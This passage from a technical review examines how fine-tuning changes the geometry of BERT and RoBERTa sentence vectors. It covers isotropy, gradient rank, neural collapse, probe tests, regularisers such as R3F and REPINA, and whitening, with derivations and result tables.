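Even so, the fall in the score might not mean that the representations have narrowed. Pretrained BERT vectors mostly point the same way, so after scaling and centring they have little variance left in any direction and score near 1 whatever their shape. Training that separates the classes spreads the vectors over more angles, which raises the variance and lowers the score. If the widest direction holds 40 percent of the variance both before and after training, while the total variance grows from 0.1 to 0.9, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.84 although the shape has not changed. The published figures average five training runs with different seeds, so a single seed is unlikely to explain the fall, but averaging doesn't rule out this effect of variance.

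### The gradient has very few directions

The case for narrowing is stronger in the mathematics of the loss. Let x be a sentence vector, and let the classification head have a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each of K classes. For a text whose correct class is y, the scores, the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss are:

z_k = w_k·x + b_k

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

loss = −ln p_y

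Write t_k for the true probability, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score z_k is p_k − t_k. Since z_k changes with x at the rate w_k, the chain rule gives

gradient on x = (p₁ − t₁)w₁ + … + (p_K − t_K)w_K

For every sentence, the gradient is a weighted sum of the K weight vectors. Each coefficient is a predicted probability minus the true one. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the coefficients add up to zero, and the gradient is a combination of differences between weight vectors. If the predicted probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the coefficients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradient is 0.2(w₂ − w₁) + 0.1(w₃ − w₁). At most K − 1 of the differences between K vectors are linearly independent, so the gradients of all the sentences together span at most K − 1 dimensions.

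With two classes, the only difference between class weight vectors is w_pos − w_neg, up to sign. If the head gives a positive review a probability of 0.9 of being positive, the gradient with respect to the review's vector is −0.1(w_pos − w_neg), so a training step moves the vector in the direction of w_pos − w_neg. A negative review that the head classifies with the same confidence moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The loss pushes the two classes apart along this one line and has no direct effect in the other 767 dimensions.

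This alone can narrow a cloud a great deal. Suppose an isotropic cloud in 768 dimensions has variance 1 in each, and half of the points move 10 units one way along some line while the other half move 10 units the opposite way. The variance along the line rises from 1 to 101, and the participation ratio P falls from 768 to about 69. The other 767 directions are unchanged, so a classifier trained on them would do exactly as well as before. A drop in P after fine-tuning can therefore come entirely from stretching, without any loss of information.

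Stretching can also raise P. Pretrained vectors start out lopsided, often because of a few outlier dimensions that have little to do with the new task. If one of the 768 directions has variance 10,000 and the rest have variance 1, P is 1.16. If training then stretches a second direction to variance 10,000, P rises to 2.16. A small increase in one variance raises P whenever that variance is below the sum of the squared variances divided by the sum of the variances. That threshold is 1 in an isotropic cloud with unit variances and about 9,300 in the lopsided one. Whether classification training lowers P therefore depends on how narrow the cloud already was and in which direction.

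The K − 1 limit doesn't apply to Rajaee and Pilehvar's experiment, because their model had no classes. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence and trained the cosine between two such averages to match human similarity ratings from 0 to 5. The gradient of cos(x, y) with respect to x is

(y/‖y‖ − cos(x, y) x/‖x‖) / ‖x‖

which points along the part of the partner's vector that is perpendicular to x. Every pair of sentences supplies a different direction. The trained model still ended up relying on few of them: the sentence vectors kept almost all of their accuracy on the task after Rajaee and Pilehvar discarded the 700 narrowest of 768 directions (a rank correlation with human ratings of 82.9, down from 84.4). So a task can concentrate its information in a small part of the space even without a classification head.

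### What the encoder does to the limit

Training cannot move a sentence vector directly. It changes the parameters of the encoder (the layers that produce the vectors), and those changes move every sentence at once. The simplest encoder is a single matrix B that multiplies some fixed input features u, so that x = Bu. Write g_j for the gradient on the vector of sentence j. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the vector of sentence i by

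Δx_i = −η × the sum over j of (u_j·u_i) g_j

The change is still a combination of the gradients, so it stays in the space spanned by the K − 1 directions. How far a sentence's representation moves depends on how much its features resemble those of the training sentences.

The limit is less exact in a transformer, where an update to a lower layer reaches the sentence vector only after passing through the attention and nonlinear steps of the layers above. The number u_j·u_i becomes a 768-by-768 matrix that depends on both sentences and can turn a gradient in almost any direction. The usual optimisers also rescale the step for each parameter separately, which changes the update's direction further. Many BERT implementations put a nonlinear layer between the [CLS] vector and the head, so the limit holds for that layer's output and only loosely for the [CLS] vector itself. The head's weights can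 also drift during training, which changes the K − 1 directions.

The derivation therefore predicts that training pulls the representations towards a few directions. It does not predict how far they move before training stops, and it is weaker evidence about middle layers than about the vectors that enter the classification head.

The same formula helps explain feature distortion, which Kumar and colleagues described in 2022. A new head starts with random weights, so in the first steps of fine-tuning the encoder adjusts its vectors to suit a head that is still close to random. This moves the vectors of sentences that resemble the training data, but sentences whose features are perpendicular to all the training features have u_j·u_i = 0, so their vectors stay where they were. The head then learns to fit the vectors that moved and fits the others badly. Kumar and colleagues proved a version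 of this for a two-layer linear network. Across ten image datasets, they also found that fine-tuning did about 2 points better on familiar images, and about 7 points worse on unfamiliar ones, than training only a new head on the frozen model.

Training can distort representations without narrowing them. If it rotates the vectors of some inputs and leaves the rest in place, the head can fail on the second group even though the overall spread is the same. A measurement of isotropy could easily miss this distortion.

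### Neural collapse

If the pull towards K − 1 directions went all the way, the result would be neural collapse. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) credits the discovery to Papyan, Han and Donoho, who in 2020 observed in deep networks trained for classification that the variance within each class, relative to the distances between the class averages, shrank towards zero. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists four properties that appear together in the last phase of training, long after the network has learned to classify its training examples:

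1. The last-layer vectors of each class collapse to their class average.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart in angle. Two classes sit at opposite ends of a line, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.
3. The head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
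4. The head in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

Cross-entropy loss alone does not explain why the vectors within a class should meet at a point, since it does not push them in any direction outside the K − 1 directions. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, can provide that push. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* cites a proof that, in certain cases, every solution that minimises cross-entropy with weight decay shows neural collapse, provided each vector can be optimised freely, as though it were a parameter.

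The part about classes shrinking to points has a short proof. Add a penalty of (μ/2)‖x‖² to the loss of each sentence and hold the head fixed. At the minimum the total gradient is zero, so

x = −(1/μ) × [(p₁ − t₁)w₁ + … + (p_K − t_K)w_K]

Any component of x outside the K − 1 directions would add to the penalty without lowering the loss, so it is zero at the minimum. The penalised loss is strictly convex in x, so it has exactly one minimum. Because the penalised loss is the same function of x for all sentences with the same label, their representations end up at the same point.

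Real fine-tuning differs from these conditions. Weight decay applies to the network's parameters, the sentences share an encoder, and training often stops after a few passes through the data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether collapse happens anyway. They suspected that it did, because collapse would have explained why retraining only the last layer on fresh data makes classifiers fairer to under-represented groups. They fine-tuned BERT-base to detect toxic comments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they fine-tuned an image network on two other datasets. Their measure compares the covariance within classes with the covariance between class averages and reaches zero at full collapse.

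They concluded that collapse either did not occur or came only after the usual number of training epochs, and they gave up their explanation. This evidence is useful because it went against their expectations, and because on two of the four datasets they used the same model as most of the isotropy research. However, it only covers full collapse and is compatible with partial narrowing towards the K − 1 directions.

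Hill and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that collapse occurs on the training set and not on held-out data. If so, sentence vectors from the training set would exaggerate how much the vectors of new text narrow. *Linguistic Collapse* adds that the theory assumes equally sized classes and noise-free labels, and few real-world labelled datasets meet both conditions. Of the four datasets Hill and colleagues used, only the inference dataset had balanced classes to begin with.

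### Whether clusters rule out isotropy

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus et al., 2024) argues that a set of vectors cannot both be isotropic and form well-defined clusters, and that a linear classifier favours clusters. If that is right, a penalty that spreads the vectors evenly works against the task the model is learning.

The silhouette score measures how well points cluster by label. For each point, it takes the average distance to the other points with the same label (cohesion) and the smallest average distance to the points of any other label (separation). The score is separation minus cohesion, divided by the larger of the two. It approaches 1 when every class is tight and far from the others, so maximising it means increasing distances between classes and reducing distances within them.

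For isotropy they start from IsoScore, which depends on the angle between the list of variances along the principal directions and a list of ones. They then replace this by a simpler quantity, the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points, so that maximising isotropy means increasing every distance, including distances within a class. That is the conflict. The step to classifiers uses the identity

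x·w = ½(‖x‖² + ‖w‖² − ‖x − w‖²)

To raise the score of the correct class, training must lengthen the vectors or move the sentence vector closer to that class's weights. It therefore pulls the sentence vectors of each class together, and in the ideal solution they become a single point.

To check this, Mickus and Attieh took vectors from existing models and trained the vectors themselves, together with a linear head, for 1,000 updates on the full dataset. They recorded the silhouette score and IsoScore during training and averaged five runs. The sentence vectors came from SBERT, a BERT-type model trained to produce them.

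| Task | Vectors | Items | Correlation of silhouette with IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film-review sentences | SBERT | 10,662 | −0.808 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | SBERT, in pairs | 9,842 | −0.878 |
| Parts of speech | word2vec | 11,462 | −0.947 |
| Broad categories of word meaning | word2vec | 2,275 | −0.978 |

As the classes became tighter, IsoScore fell. The same happened on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, with three SBERT models and 250 updates each. Every correlation was below −0.838.

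The experiments confirm that classification training pushes the two scores in opposite directions when the vectors are unconstrained. The K − 1 limit applied almost exactly because each sentence had its own free parameters and there was no encoder to cause deviations. But the correlations are less impressive than they look, because they compare two quantities over the steps of one training run, and any two quantities that change steadily in opposite directions will correlate strongly. The experiments also had no isotropy penalty, so they can't show that a model would have to give up accuracy to keep its vectors spread out.

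The general claim that clusters and isotropy are incompatible is false, as a count of directions shows. Suppose every class has shrunk to a point, the extreme case of clustering. K points span at most K − 1 directions around their centre, so the participation ratio is at most K − 1, and

IsoScore ≤ (K − 2) / (d − 1)

Classes of equal size that are all equally far apart reach this ceiling. In the 768 dimensions of BERT-base it takes the following values.

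| Classes | Largest participation ratio | Largest IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 77 | 76 | 0.10 |
| 385 | 384 | 0.50 |
| 769 | 768 | 1 |

With 769 equidistant classes in 768 dimensions, the vectors are perfectly clustered (a silhouette score of 1) and perfectly isotropic. Similarly, three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle in two dimensions have the same variance in every direction and an IsoScore of 1. The conflict between clustering and isotropy that Mickus and Attieh describe is severe for sentiment analysis and weakens as the number of classes approaches the number of dimensions. It is worst with two or three classes, which is how many most benchmark tasks for fine-tuning have.

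Mickus and Attieh make their error when they simplify IsoScore. The cosine between the list of variances and the list of ones equals √(P/d), which is the total variance divided by the product of √d and the Euclidean length of the variance list. They keep only the total variance, which doesn't measure how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions. Points spread far along a single line, for example, have a large total variance but an IsoScore of 0.

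The table assumes that the classes have shrunk to points, but a linear head can separate classes that haven't. Suppose two classes lie at −a and +a along one direction, with no variation within a class in that direction, and both vary with variance a² in each of the other 767. Every direction then has variance a², so the cloud is perfectly isotropic, yet a linear head can still separate the classes without a mistake. The silhouette score is only about 0.001, because almost all of the distance between two points comes from the 767 shared directions. Isotropy here rules out tight clusters but still allows accurate classification. A penalty that spreads the vectors would therefore conflict less with learning the task than with the late stages of training, when the loss is already low and the classes are contracting.

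Mickus and Attieh list several of these gaps among their limitations. They did not prove formally that the best linear classifier must also satisfy the clustering objective, and they acknowledge ignoring the denominator of the cosine. Three of their four main experiments depart slightly from the assumptions of their argument. The argument covers only the best possible solutions on the training data, so it cannot be used to predict accuracy on new text. They have not extended it to classifiers with nonlinear layers, but they expect the output vectors of such networks to be anisotropic and are less sure about the inner layers.

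They also acknowledge that enforcing isotropy could be a reasonable form of regularisation, because it would keep the vectors from being tied to one classification structure. In the two-class example, it would preserve variance in the 767 directions the head does not use.

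## Testing whether fine-tuning lost useful information, and limiting the change

Keeping variance in the directions that a classification head ignores is worthwhile only if those directions hold information that another task could use. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen vectors. If fine-tuning on film reviews preserves information about paraphrase, a probe should learn to detect paraphrases from the fine-tuned model's vectors about as well as from the pretrained model's.

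### The probe test

Call the fine-tuning task A and the other task B. The test has four steps.

1. Train a linear probe for B on the pretrained model's sentence vectors, leaving the model unchanged, and record the probe's score on held-out examples.
2. Fine-tune the model on A, then freeze it.
3. Train a new probe for B on the fine-tuned model's vectors, with the same examples and settings.
4. Compare both scores with the score of a constant guess, which always gives the commonest label.

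The drop from step 1 to step 3 estimates how much information was lost. An experiment that skips step 1 can rank fine-tuning methods but can't show how much each one lost.

The probe in step 3 has to be new because fine-tuning can rotate or shift the vectors, which breaks an old probe without destroying any information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that old probes on a language model fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, although the information was still fully recoverable. When the training also pulled each vector towards a lossy reconstruction of itself, new probes lost accuracy too. The model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, did not change, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the loss.

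Fine-tuning can also lose only part of the useful information. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) examined image classifiers that learned one task after another. A linear translation of the later vectors restored most of the probe accuracy on the first task, but recovery was incomplete for every training method except one.

A high probe score also needs checking. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists controls from earlier work, including probes trained on shuffled labels and probes on randomly initialised encoders. Even a random network preserves some information about which words a sentence contains, so only the margin above its score counts as pretrained knowledge. A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method could often recover a word's parent category from Qwen3 14B, but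 the directions it found only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. Whether the model uses the information matters less to someone who plans to train a new head on the vectors.

### Three versions on RoBERTa

Aghajanyan and colleagues ran the test in three ways, all with tasks from GLUE. In the simplest, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a task of classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, and then trained a linear probe for each of six other tasks. Probe scores were worse after standard fine-tuning than after the alternatives on all six.

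In the chained version, they continued fine-tuning the same model on three more tasks: whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether one text follows from another (RTE). After each task, they probed for sentiment again. The sentiment score fell under standard fine-tuning and varied much less under their methods. In the cyclic version, they went through all four tasks three times, probing each task just before training the model on it again. The model retained more information from one cycle to the next with their method R4F than with standard fine-tuning.

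The published graphs of these results compare fine-tuning methods only with one another, so they don't measure how much useful information was lost relative to the pretrained model.

The probes' training settings also complicate the result. They were the same as for fine-tuning, with learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00001, which suit small adjustments to a pretrained network but are slow for a new layer. The Adam optimiser moves a weight by at most about the learning rate at each step, so over the 3,120 updates for RTE, with a rate that falls steadily to zero, no weight can move more than about 0.016. A probe needs large weights to read a direction that has shrunk, so these probes may have missed information still present in narrow directions.

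### R3F and R4F

Their remedies come from trust-region methods, which limit how far each training step can change a model's behaviour. Ideally, each update would change the distribution of the representations by only a fixed amount. Aghajanyan and colleagues could not compute that distribution, so they penalised something simpler:

loss = task loss + λ × KL_S(g(f(x)), g(f(x + z)))

Here x is the input's token embeddings, f is the encoder, g is the classification head and z is random noise with a scale of 0.00001. KL_S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities with and without noise added to x, summed over both directions. The penalty is large when the noise changes the predictions.

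R4F extends R3F by dividing each weight matrix in the head by its largest singular value, so that the head cannot magnify differences between sentence vectors. Both methods need one extra forward pass per step, whereas the earlier method SMART uses several extra forward and backward passes to search for the most damaging noise.

Neither penalty refers to the pretrained model. A model that has discarded everything except sentiment still has a penalty close to zero if its predictions are smooth. If R3F preserves information, it therefore does so indirectly, because smoother training happens to change the encoder less.

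The main GLUE comparison used RoBERTa-large and reported the best of ten random seeds on the development set. Picking the best seed favours methods whose results vary a lot, so the medians are the better guide. "Standard" in the table includes longer training and a correction to the optimiser. CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, uses Matthews correlation times 100 instead of accuracy.

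| Task | Figure | Standard | R3F | R4F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | best of 10 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| | median | 89.1 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | best of 10 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| | median | 68.4 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | best of 10 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| | median | 96.9 | 96.2 | 96.8 |

R3F raised the median score by about two points on paraphrase and grammaticality but lowered it by 0.7 points on sentiment. On the large inference task MNLI, the medians were 90.8 for standard fine-tuning, 91.1 for R3F and 90.0 for R4F.

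XNLI is a more direct test of retention. The multilingual model XLM-R learns an inference task from English examples only, so its scores in 14 other languages depend on what it keeps from pretraining. Over five runs, the average score across all 15 languages was 80.9 with standard fine-tuning, 81.2 with R3F and 81.4 with R4F. The Swahili score fell from 73.9 to 72.6 with R3F and 72.7 with R4F. The average gains are small, even though lost information should hurt most in this setting.

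### REPINA

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, compared the fine-tuned vectors with the pretrained ones directly. Their method, REPINA, asks whether some function φ can recover the old vectors from the new:

loss = task loss + λ × min over φ of Σ ‖f_pre(x) − φ(f_fin(x))‖²

The sum runs over the training sentences of the fine-tuning task. If φ can be any linear map, shifting or rescaling the vectors does not increase the sum, but losing a direction does.

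In the linear case, the penalty equals the average squared error of linear probes on the fine-tuned vectors over random tasks. Each task is defined by a random vector u, with u·f_pre(x) as the target for sentence x, so a linear probe on the pretrained vectors can solve it perfectly. If W is the matrix that best reconstructs the pretrained vectors from the fine-tuned ones, the best probe on the fine-tuned vectors has an error of u·(f_pre(x) − W f_fin(x)). When the entries of u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error over all such tasks is ‖f_pre(x) − W f_fin(x)‖², which is the penalty.

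The guarantee covers only the sentences in the training set. BERT-large, the model they used, has 1,024 dimensions. With fewer than 1,024 training sentences, a linear map can usually reproduce their pretrained vectors exactly, even if the model has lost a lot of information about other text.

REPINA has two versions, which use different choices of φ. REPINA-I leaves the vectors as they are, so the penalty is the squared distance from the pretrained values at layer 5, 10 or 20 of BERT-large's 24. REPINA-MLP uses a two-layer neural network on the final layer's vectors. REPINA-I works badly on the final layer. With 1,000 training examples, it averaged 74.5 across the 13 tasks when applied there, against 77.3 with no penalty and 79.7 on an intermediate layer. This is probably because the last layers have to change to do the task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance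 in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models layer by layer and found the largest changes in the later layers for every model and task.

One of the two REPINA variants had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks. REPINA-MLP beat standard fine-tuning by an average of 2.0 points on seven GLUE tasks and 4.5 on six others. But about 3.9 of those 4.5 points come from one dataset, SciTail, where standard fine-tuning scored 71.6 and REPINA-MLP 94.8. All the other methods except R3F reached at least 93 there, so standard fine-tuning's score was unusually low. On the other five datasets in that group, the average gain was 0.8 points.

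The standard runs were unstable. Razdaibiedina and colleagues discarded any run that did about as badly as a constant guess, which removed 34 percent of the standard runs and none of the REPINA-I runs. They used a batch size of 1 on eight of the 13 datasets and did not tune the learning rate for each method, which may have weakened the baseline. When they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs on two tasks, REPINA-I scored 75.1 and 62.5, compared with 74.4 and 62.4 for adding a little noise to the inputs.

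REPINA-I also beat standard fine-tuning by 0.4 to 1.1 points when it was trained on 200 examples per class and tested on a related dataset, such as training on full film reviews and testing on sentences from film reviews. REPINA-I took about 46 percent longer to train than standard fine-tuning, and REPINA-MLP took 89 percent longer.

### What the REPINA probes found

For the probe test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on one of eight tasks, froze it and trained a new top layer for each of the 12 remaining tasks. The comparison included three simpler remedies: the input noise already mentioned, weight consolidation (a penalty on the distance between old and new weights) and resetting the top few layers before training. The probe scores shown below are averages over all eight starting tasks. They combine accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation, so they are useful only for comparing methods.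 Always guessing the same answer would score about 34 on average.

| Method | Probe average | Points above a constant guess | GM-5 | GM-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.4 | 5 | 396 | 92 |
| Input noise | 41.7 | 8 | 482 | 119 |
| Weight consolidation | 43.2 | 9 | 484 | 118 |
| Resetting top layers | 44.0 | 10 | 426 | 91 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 5 | 398 | 93 |
| REPINA-I | 48.1 | 14 | 584 | 135 |
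| REPINA-MLP | 47.1 | 13 | 463 | 91 |

R3F did not help here, which conflicts with the results of Aghajanyan and colleagues. The two sets of experiments used different models and batch sizes, and Razdaibiedina and colleagues did not test R4F. Still, a method that reliably prevented information loss should have beaten standard fine-tuning. R3F also has no term that compares the model with its pretrained state.

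The average for standard fine-tuning includes two extreme cases. After standard fine-tuning on RTE or MNLI, all 12 probes scored exactly what a constant guess would. Ordinary narrowing is unlikely to cause this. A failed run, in which the encoder gives nearly the same vector for every sentence, seems more likely. Without those two starting tasks, the averages are 41.1 for standard fine-tuning, 38.6 for R3F, 47.0 for REPINA-I and 47.8 for REPINA-MLP. REPINA's advantage is smaller but remains.

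The REPINA paper did not probe BERT-large before fine-tuning, so REPINA may have kept nearly everything a probe could read from the pretrained model, or only a modest part of it. The probes that did no better than a constant guess might also have needed longer training.

### Whether spread predicts what a probe can read

The last two columns of the table are measures of spread that Razdaibiedina and colleagues proposed as a cheaper substitute for probing. They start from the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between every pair of sentence vectors, and take its largest eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_k:

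GM-k = (λ₁ × … × λ_k)^(1/k)

HM-k = 1 / (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_k)

GM-k is the geometric mean of the top k eigenvalues, and HM-k is their harmonic mean divided by k. Both are small if any of the top k directions is narrow. The values of k were 5, 10 and 20 because the remaining eigenvalues were close to zero.

Unlike IsoScore, these scores depend on the length of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies each eigenvalue by four, so GM-k and HM-k also rise fourfold, although the cloud keeps the same shape. The scores also grow with the number of sentences. Because the vectors aren't centred first, λ₁ largely reflects their shared mean. A comparison is fair only between models that process the same sentences and produce vectors of similar length.

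Across the seven methods, GM-5 and the probe average have a rank correlation of 0.68, below the roughly 0.79 needed for significance at the 5 percent level with seven points. The correlation also depends on k: it is 0.07 for GM-10 and 0.14 for GM-20. Within each of the eight starting tasks, the correlation between GM-5 and the probe average ranges from 0.25 for news topics to 0.96 for RTE and QQP, with an average of 0.75. The highest values come partly from collapsed models. On RTE, standard fine-tuning had a GM-5 of 0.06, against 497 for REPINA-I, and its probes learned nothing. Near-total collapse therefore destroys information, but this is only weak evidence about the effect of milder narrowing.

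REPINA-MLP shows that a model can keep information without spreading out its vectors. It scored 7.7 points higher on the probes than standard fine-tuning, nearly as large a gain as REPINA-I's. Its GM-5 was only 17 percent higher than the standard model's, and its GM-10 was slightly lower. In both models, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix averages 0.91 of the sum of the eigenvalues, a share that doesn't depend on the vectors' length. The loss should produce this result, because the network φ can stretch a narrow direction back to its old width.

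Razdaibiedina and colleagues justify the two scores with a regression argument. If a linear probe learns from labels with noise of variance 1, the expected squared error of its weights is the sum of 1/λ over all directions, where λ is the eigenvalue for each direction. This sum is large when some directions are narrow. But an error in the weight for a narrow direction affects the predictions less, because the vectors vary little along it. The expected squared error of the predictions on the same n sentences is d/n, where d is the number of dimensions, regardless of the eigenvalues. Narrowness still matters if the vectors are noisy, the probe's weights are limited, or new text varies more in the narrow directions than the training text did.

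A measure of spread can also show a collapse when the information is still in the model. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new people. When the new answers came from a different region of the vocabulary, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly eroded.

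Training on the new facts had pushed all the old hidden states in the same direction, because the inputs share much of their structure. Normalisation then made the states look alike and scaled down the part that distinguished one fact from another. In a simplified model, the correct answer for most old facts still ranked first among the answers from its own region, even at the lowest point. Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse in the transformer. At this stage, a cosine measure would show severe degeneration, but a newly trained probe could compensate for much of the shift. The permanent loss came later, from small changes specific to each fact.

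Giving a probe more dimensions doesn't always make it more accurate. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) trained sentiment probes on Pythia models, keeping only the top principal directions of the vectors. With large training sets, each additional direction improved accuracy, but with small ones, probes on the models pretrained longest did better with fewer directions, presumably because the extra ones gave the probe more noise to fit. Across 108 small models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final vector into scores for each word, predicted performance only loosely.

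### When keeping the pretrained vectors is a mistake

A penalty on change assumes that the pretrained vectors are worth keeping. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that pretrained models with higher probe accuracy tended to do better on downstream tasks after fine-tuning.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, trained models on invented facts built on real ones. For example, they gave each continent an arbitrary animal, taught a model that Paris goes with "crab", and checked whether it gave Munich the same label. In each of 11 models, accuracy on the held-out names across 70 relations correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation from the pretrained model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the model's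 recall of the original facts, the numbers of answers and training names, and how often the names occur in pretraining text. If fine-tuning makes a relation harder to read linearly, later training that builds on it may generalize less well even if the model can still state the facts, but they did not test this.

The opposite case is a model whose pretrained vectors don't suit the new task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The data described geometric relations between 5,175 cities without giving their coordinates. They fine-tuned each model to compute an angle between four cities, all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixed groups. Plain fine-tuning reached a median accuracy of 0.89 on questions like those in training, whether or not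 the model could handle mixed groups. Models with poor pretrained vectors reached this accuracy by reshaping them.

Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the vectors, similar to REPINA-I. Accuracy on the familiar questions now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and models that did better on them also tended to generalise better (a correlation of 0.67). The penalty stopped many models from learning the task properly. Of the four models they checked for forgetting of the pretraining tasks, it reduced forgetting only in the one that generalised best.

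A drift penalty can preserve bad vectors as well as good ones, and it is hard to know beforehand which a model has. Probing the pretrained model helps a little. In these experiments, the 10% of models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 that later generalised well.

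## Whitening the representations after fine-tuning

A penalty on change has to act during training. Whitening takes less computation. It is applied after ordinary fine-tuning and uses a fixed formula to spread out the sentence vectors. It needs no labels and can make the vectors perfectly isotropic. It often makes pretrained models much better at measuring sentence similarity, but its effects on fine-tuned models range from moderate gains to large losses.

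### Two ways to spread out a finished cloud

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, whiten n sentence vectors (written as rows) in five steps:

1. Average the vectors to get the mean μ.
2. Compute their covariance matrix Σ.
3. Decompose it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances v₁ to v_d along them.
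4. Form the matrix W = UΛ^(−1/2), which divides each principal direction by its standard deviation.
5. Replace every vector x with (x − μ)W.

The new covariance matrix, WᵀΣW, is the identity, so the vectors have an IsoScore of 1. Keeping only the first k columns of W also reduces the vectors to k dimensions by discarding the directions with the least variance. Other versions of whitening rotate the result afterwards, which leaves distances and cosines unchanged, so the choice of version matters only to a classifier whose training depends on the axes.

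Mu and Viswanath remove the widest directions instead. They subtract the mean, find the principal directions u₁ to u_d, and delete each vector's component along the first D of them:

new x = (x − μ) − [(x − μ)·u₁]u₁ − … − [(x − μ)·u_D]u_D

The suggested number of directions to remove, D, is about d/100, which is 3 for 300-dimensional word embeddings and about 8 for BERT-base. The remaining directions keep their original variances. Removal loses the information in the deleted directions, while full whitening is reversible because multiplying by the inverse of W and adding μ restores the original vectors.

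### Why pretrained models gain

Similarity tests compute the rank correlation between human ratings of sentence pairs and the cosines of the model's vectors for those pairs, then multiply it by 100. They don't train a classifier, which could learn to ignore unhelpful directions in the vectors.

Su and colleagues justify whitening by noting that the usual cosine formula assumes perpendicular axes with the same scale, and they treat isotropy as a sign that the assumption holds. This argument is loose, because representations can be anisotropic for a good reason, such as when they form two well-separated classes.

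To see why whitening helps, suppose that one of 768 axes reflects how common a sentence's words are and has a standard deviation of 10, while the other 767 have a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared distance between two sentences then averages 2 × 100 + 767 × 2 × 0.01, or about 215, and word frequency accounts for 93 percent of it. After whitening, each axis contributes 2, so word frequency accounts for 2 out of 1,536. The example is plausible because Mu and Viswanath found that the top two directions of the word embeddings they studied largely encode word frequency.

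When each sentence was represented by the average of its word embeddings, removing the top directions raised the mean score on 21 similarity datasets from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec.

Su and colleagues whitened sentence vectors from pretrained BERT-base and tested them on seven datasets. When they computed μ and W from the test dataset's own sentences, without the ratings, the score on the best-known dataset, STS-B, rose from 59.0 to 71.3. When they used unrelated sentences instead, it rose to 68.2. The average gains over the seven datasets were 5.5 and 3.9 points respectively, though the SICK-R score fell in both cases.

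The gain can be larger across languages. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, used the multilingual model XLM-R to find each sentence's translation among candidates in another language. Whitening raised accuracy from 50.4 to 70.0 percent. A version of XLM-R with extra training on translated sentences reached 85.2 percent without whitening, so whitening closed a little over half of the gap between the two models. One outlier dimension accounted for 0.77 of XLM-R's mean cosine of 0.92, but setting it to zero raised accuracy only to 53.0 percent.

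### Sentence similarity after fine-tuning

Rajaee and Pilehvar tested several of these corrections on BERT and RoBERTa, before and after fine-tuning on STS-B. Their strongest method centres each of the 27 clusters of token vectors and then removes that cluster's 12 widest directions. The table shows their similarity scores. (They did not report removing the narrowest directions from the pretrained models.)

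| Correction | BERT, pretrained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pretrained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 84.4 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
| Subtract the mean | 59.7 | 84.9 | 37.7 | 81.3 |
| Subtract each cluster's mean | 67.7 | 80.1 | 60.3 | 76.0 |
| Remove the 12 widest directions | 69.2 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
| Remove the 12 widest in each cluster | 74.0 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 61.0 |
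| Remove the 700 narrowest directions | | 82.9 | | 78.6 |

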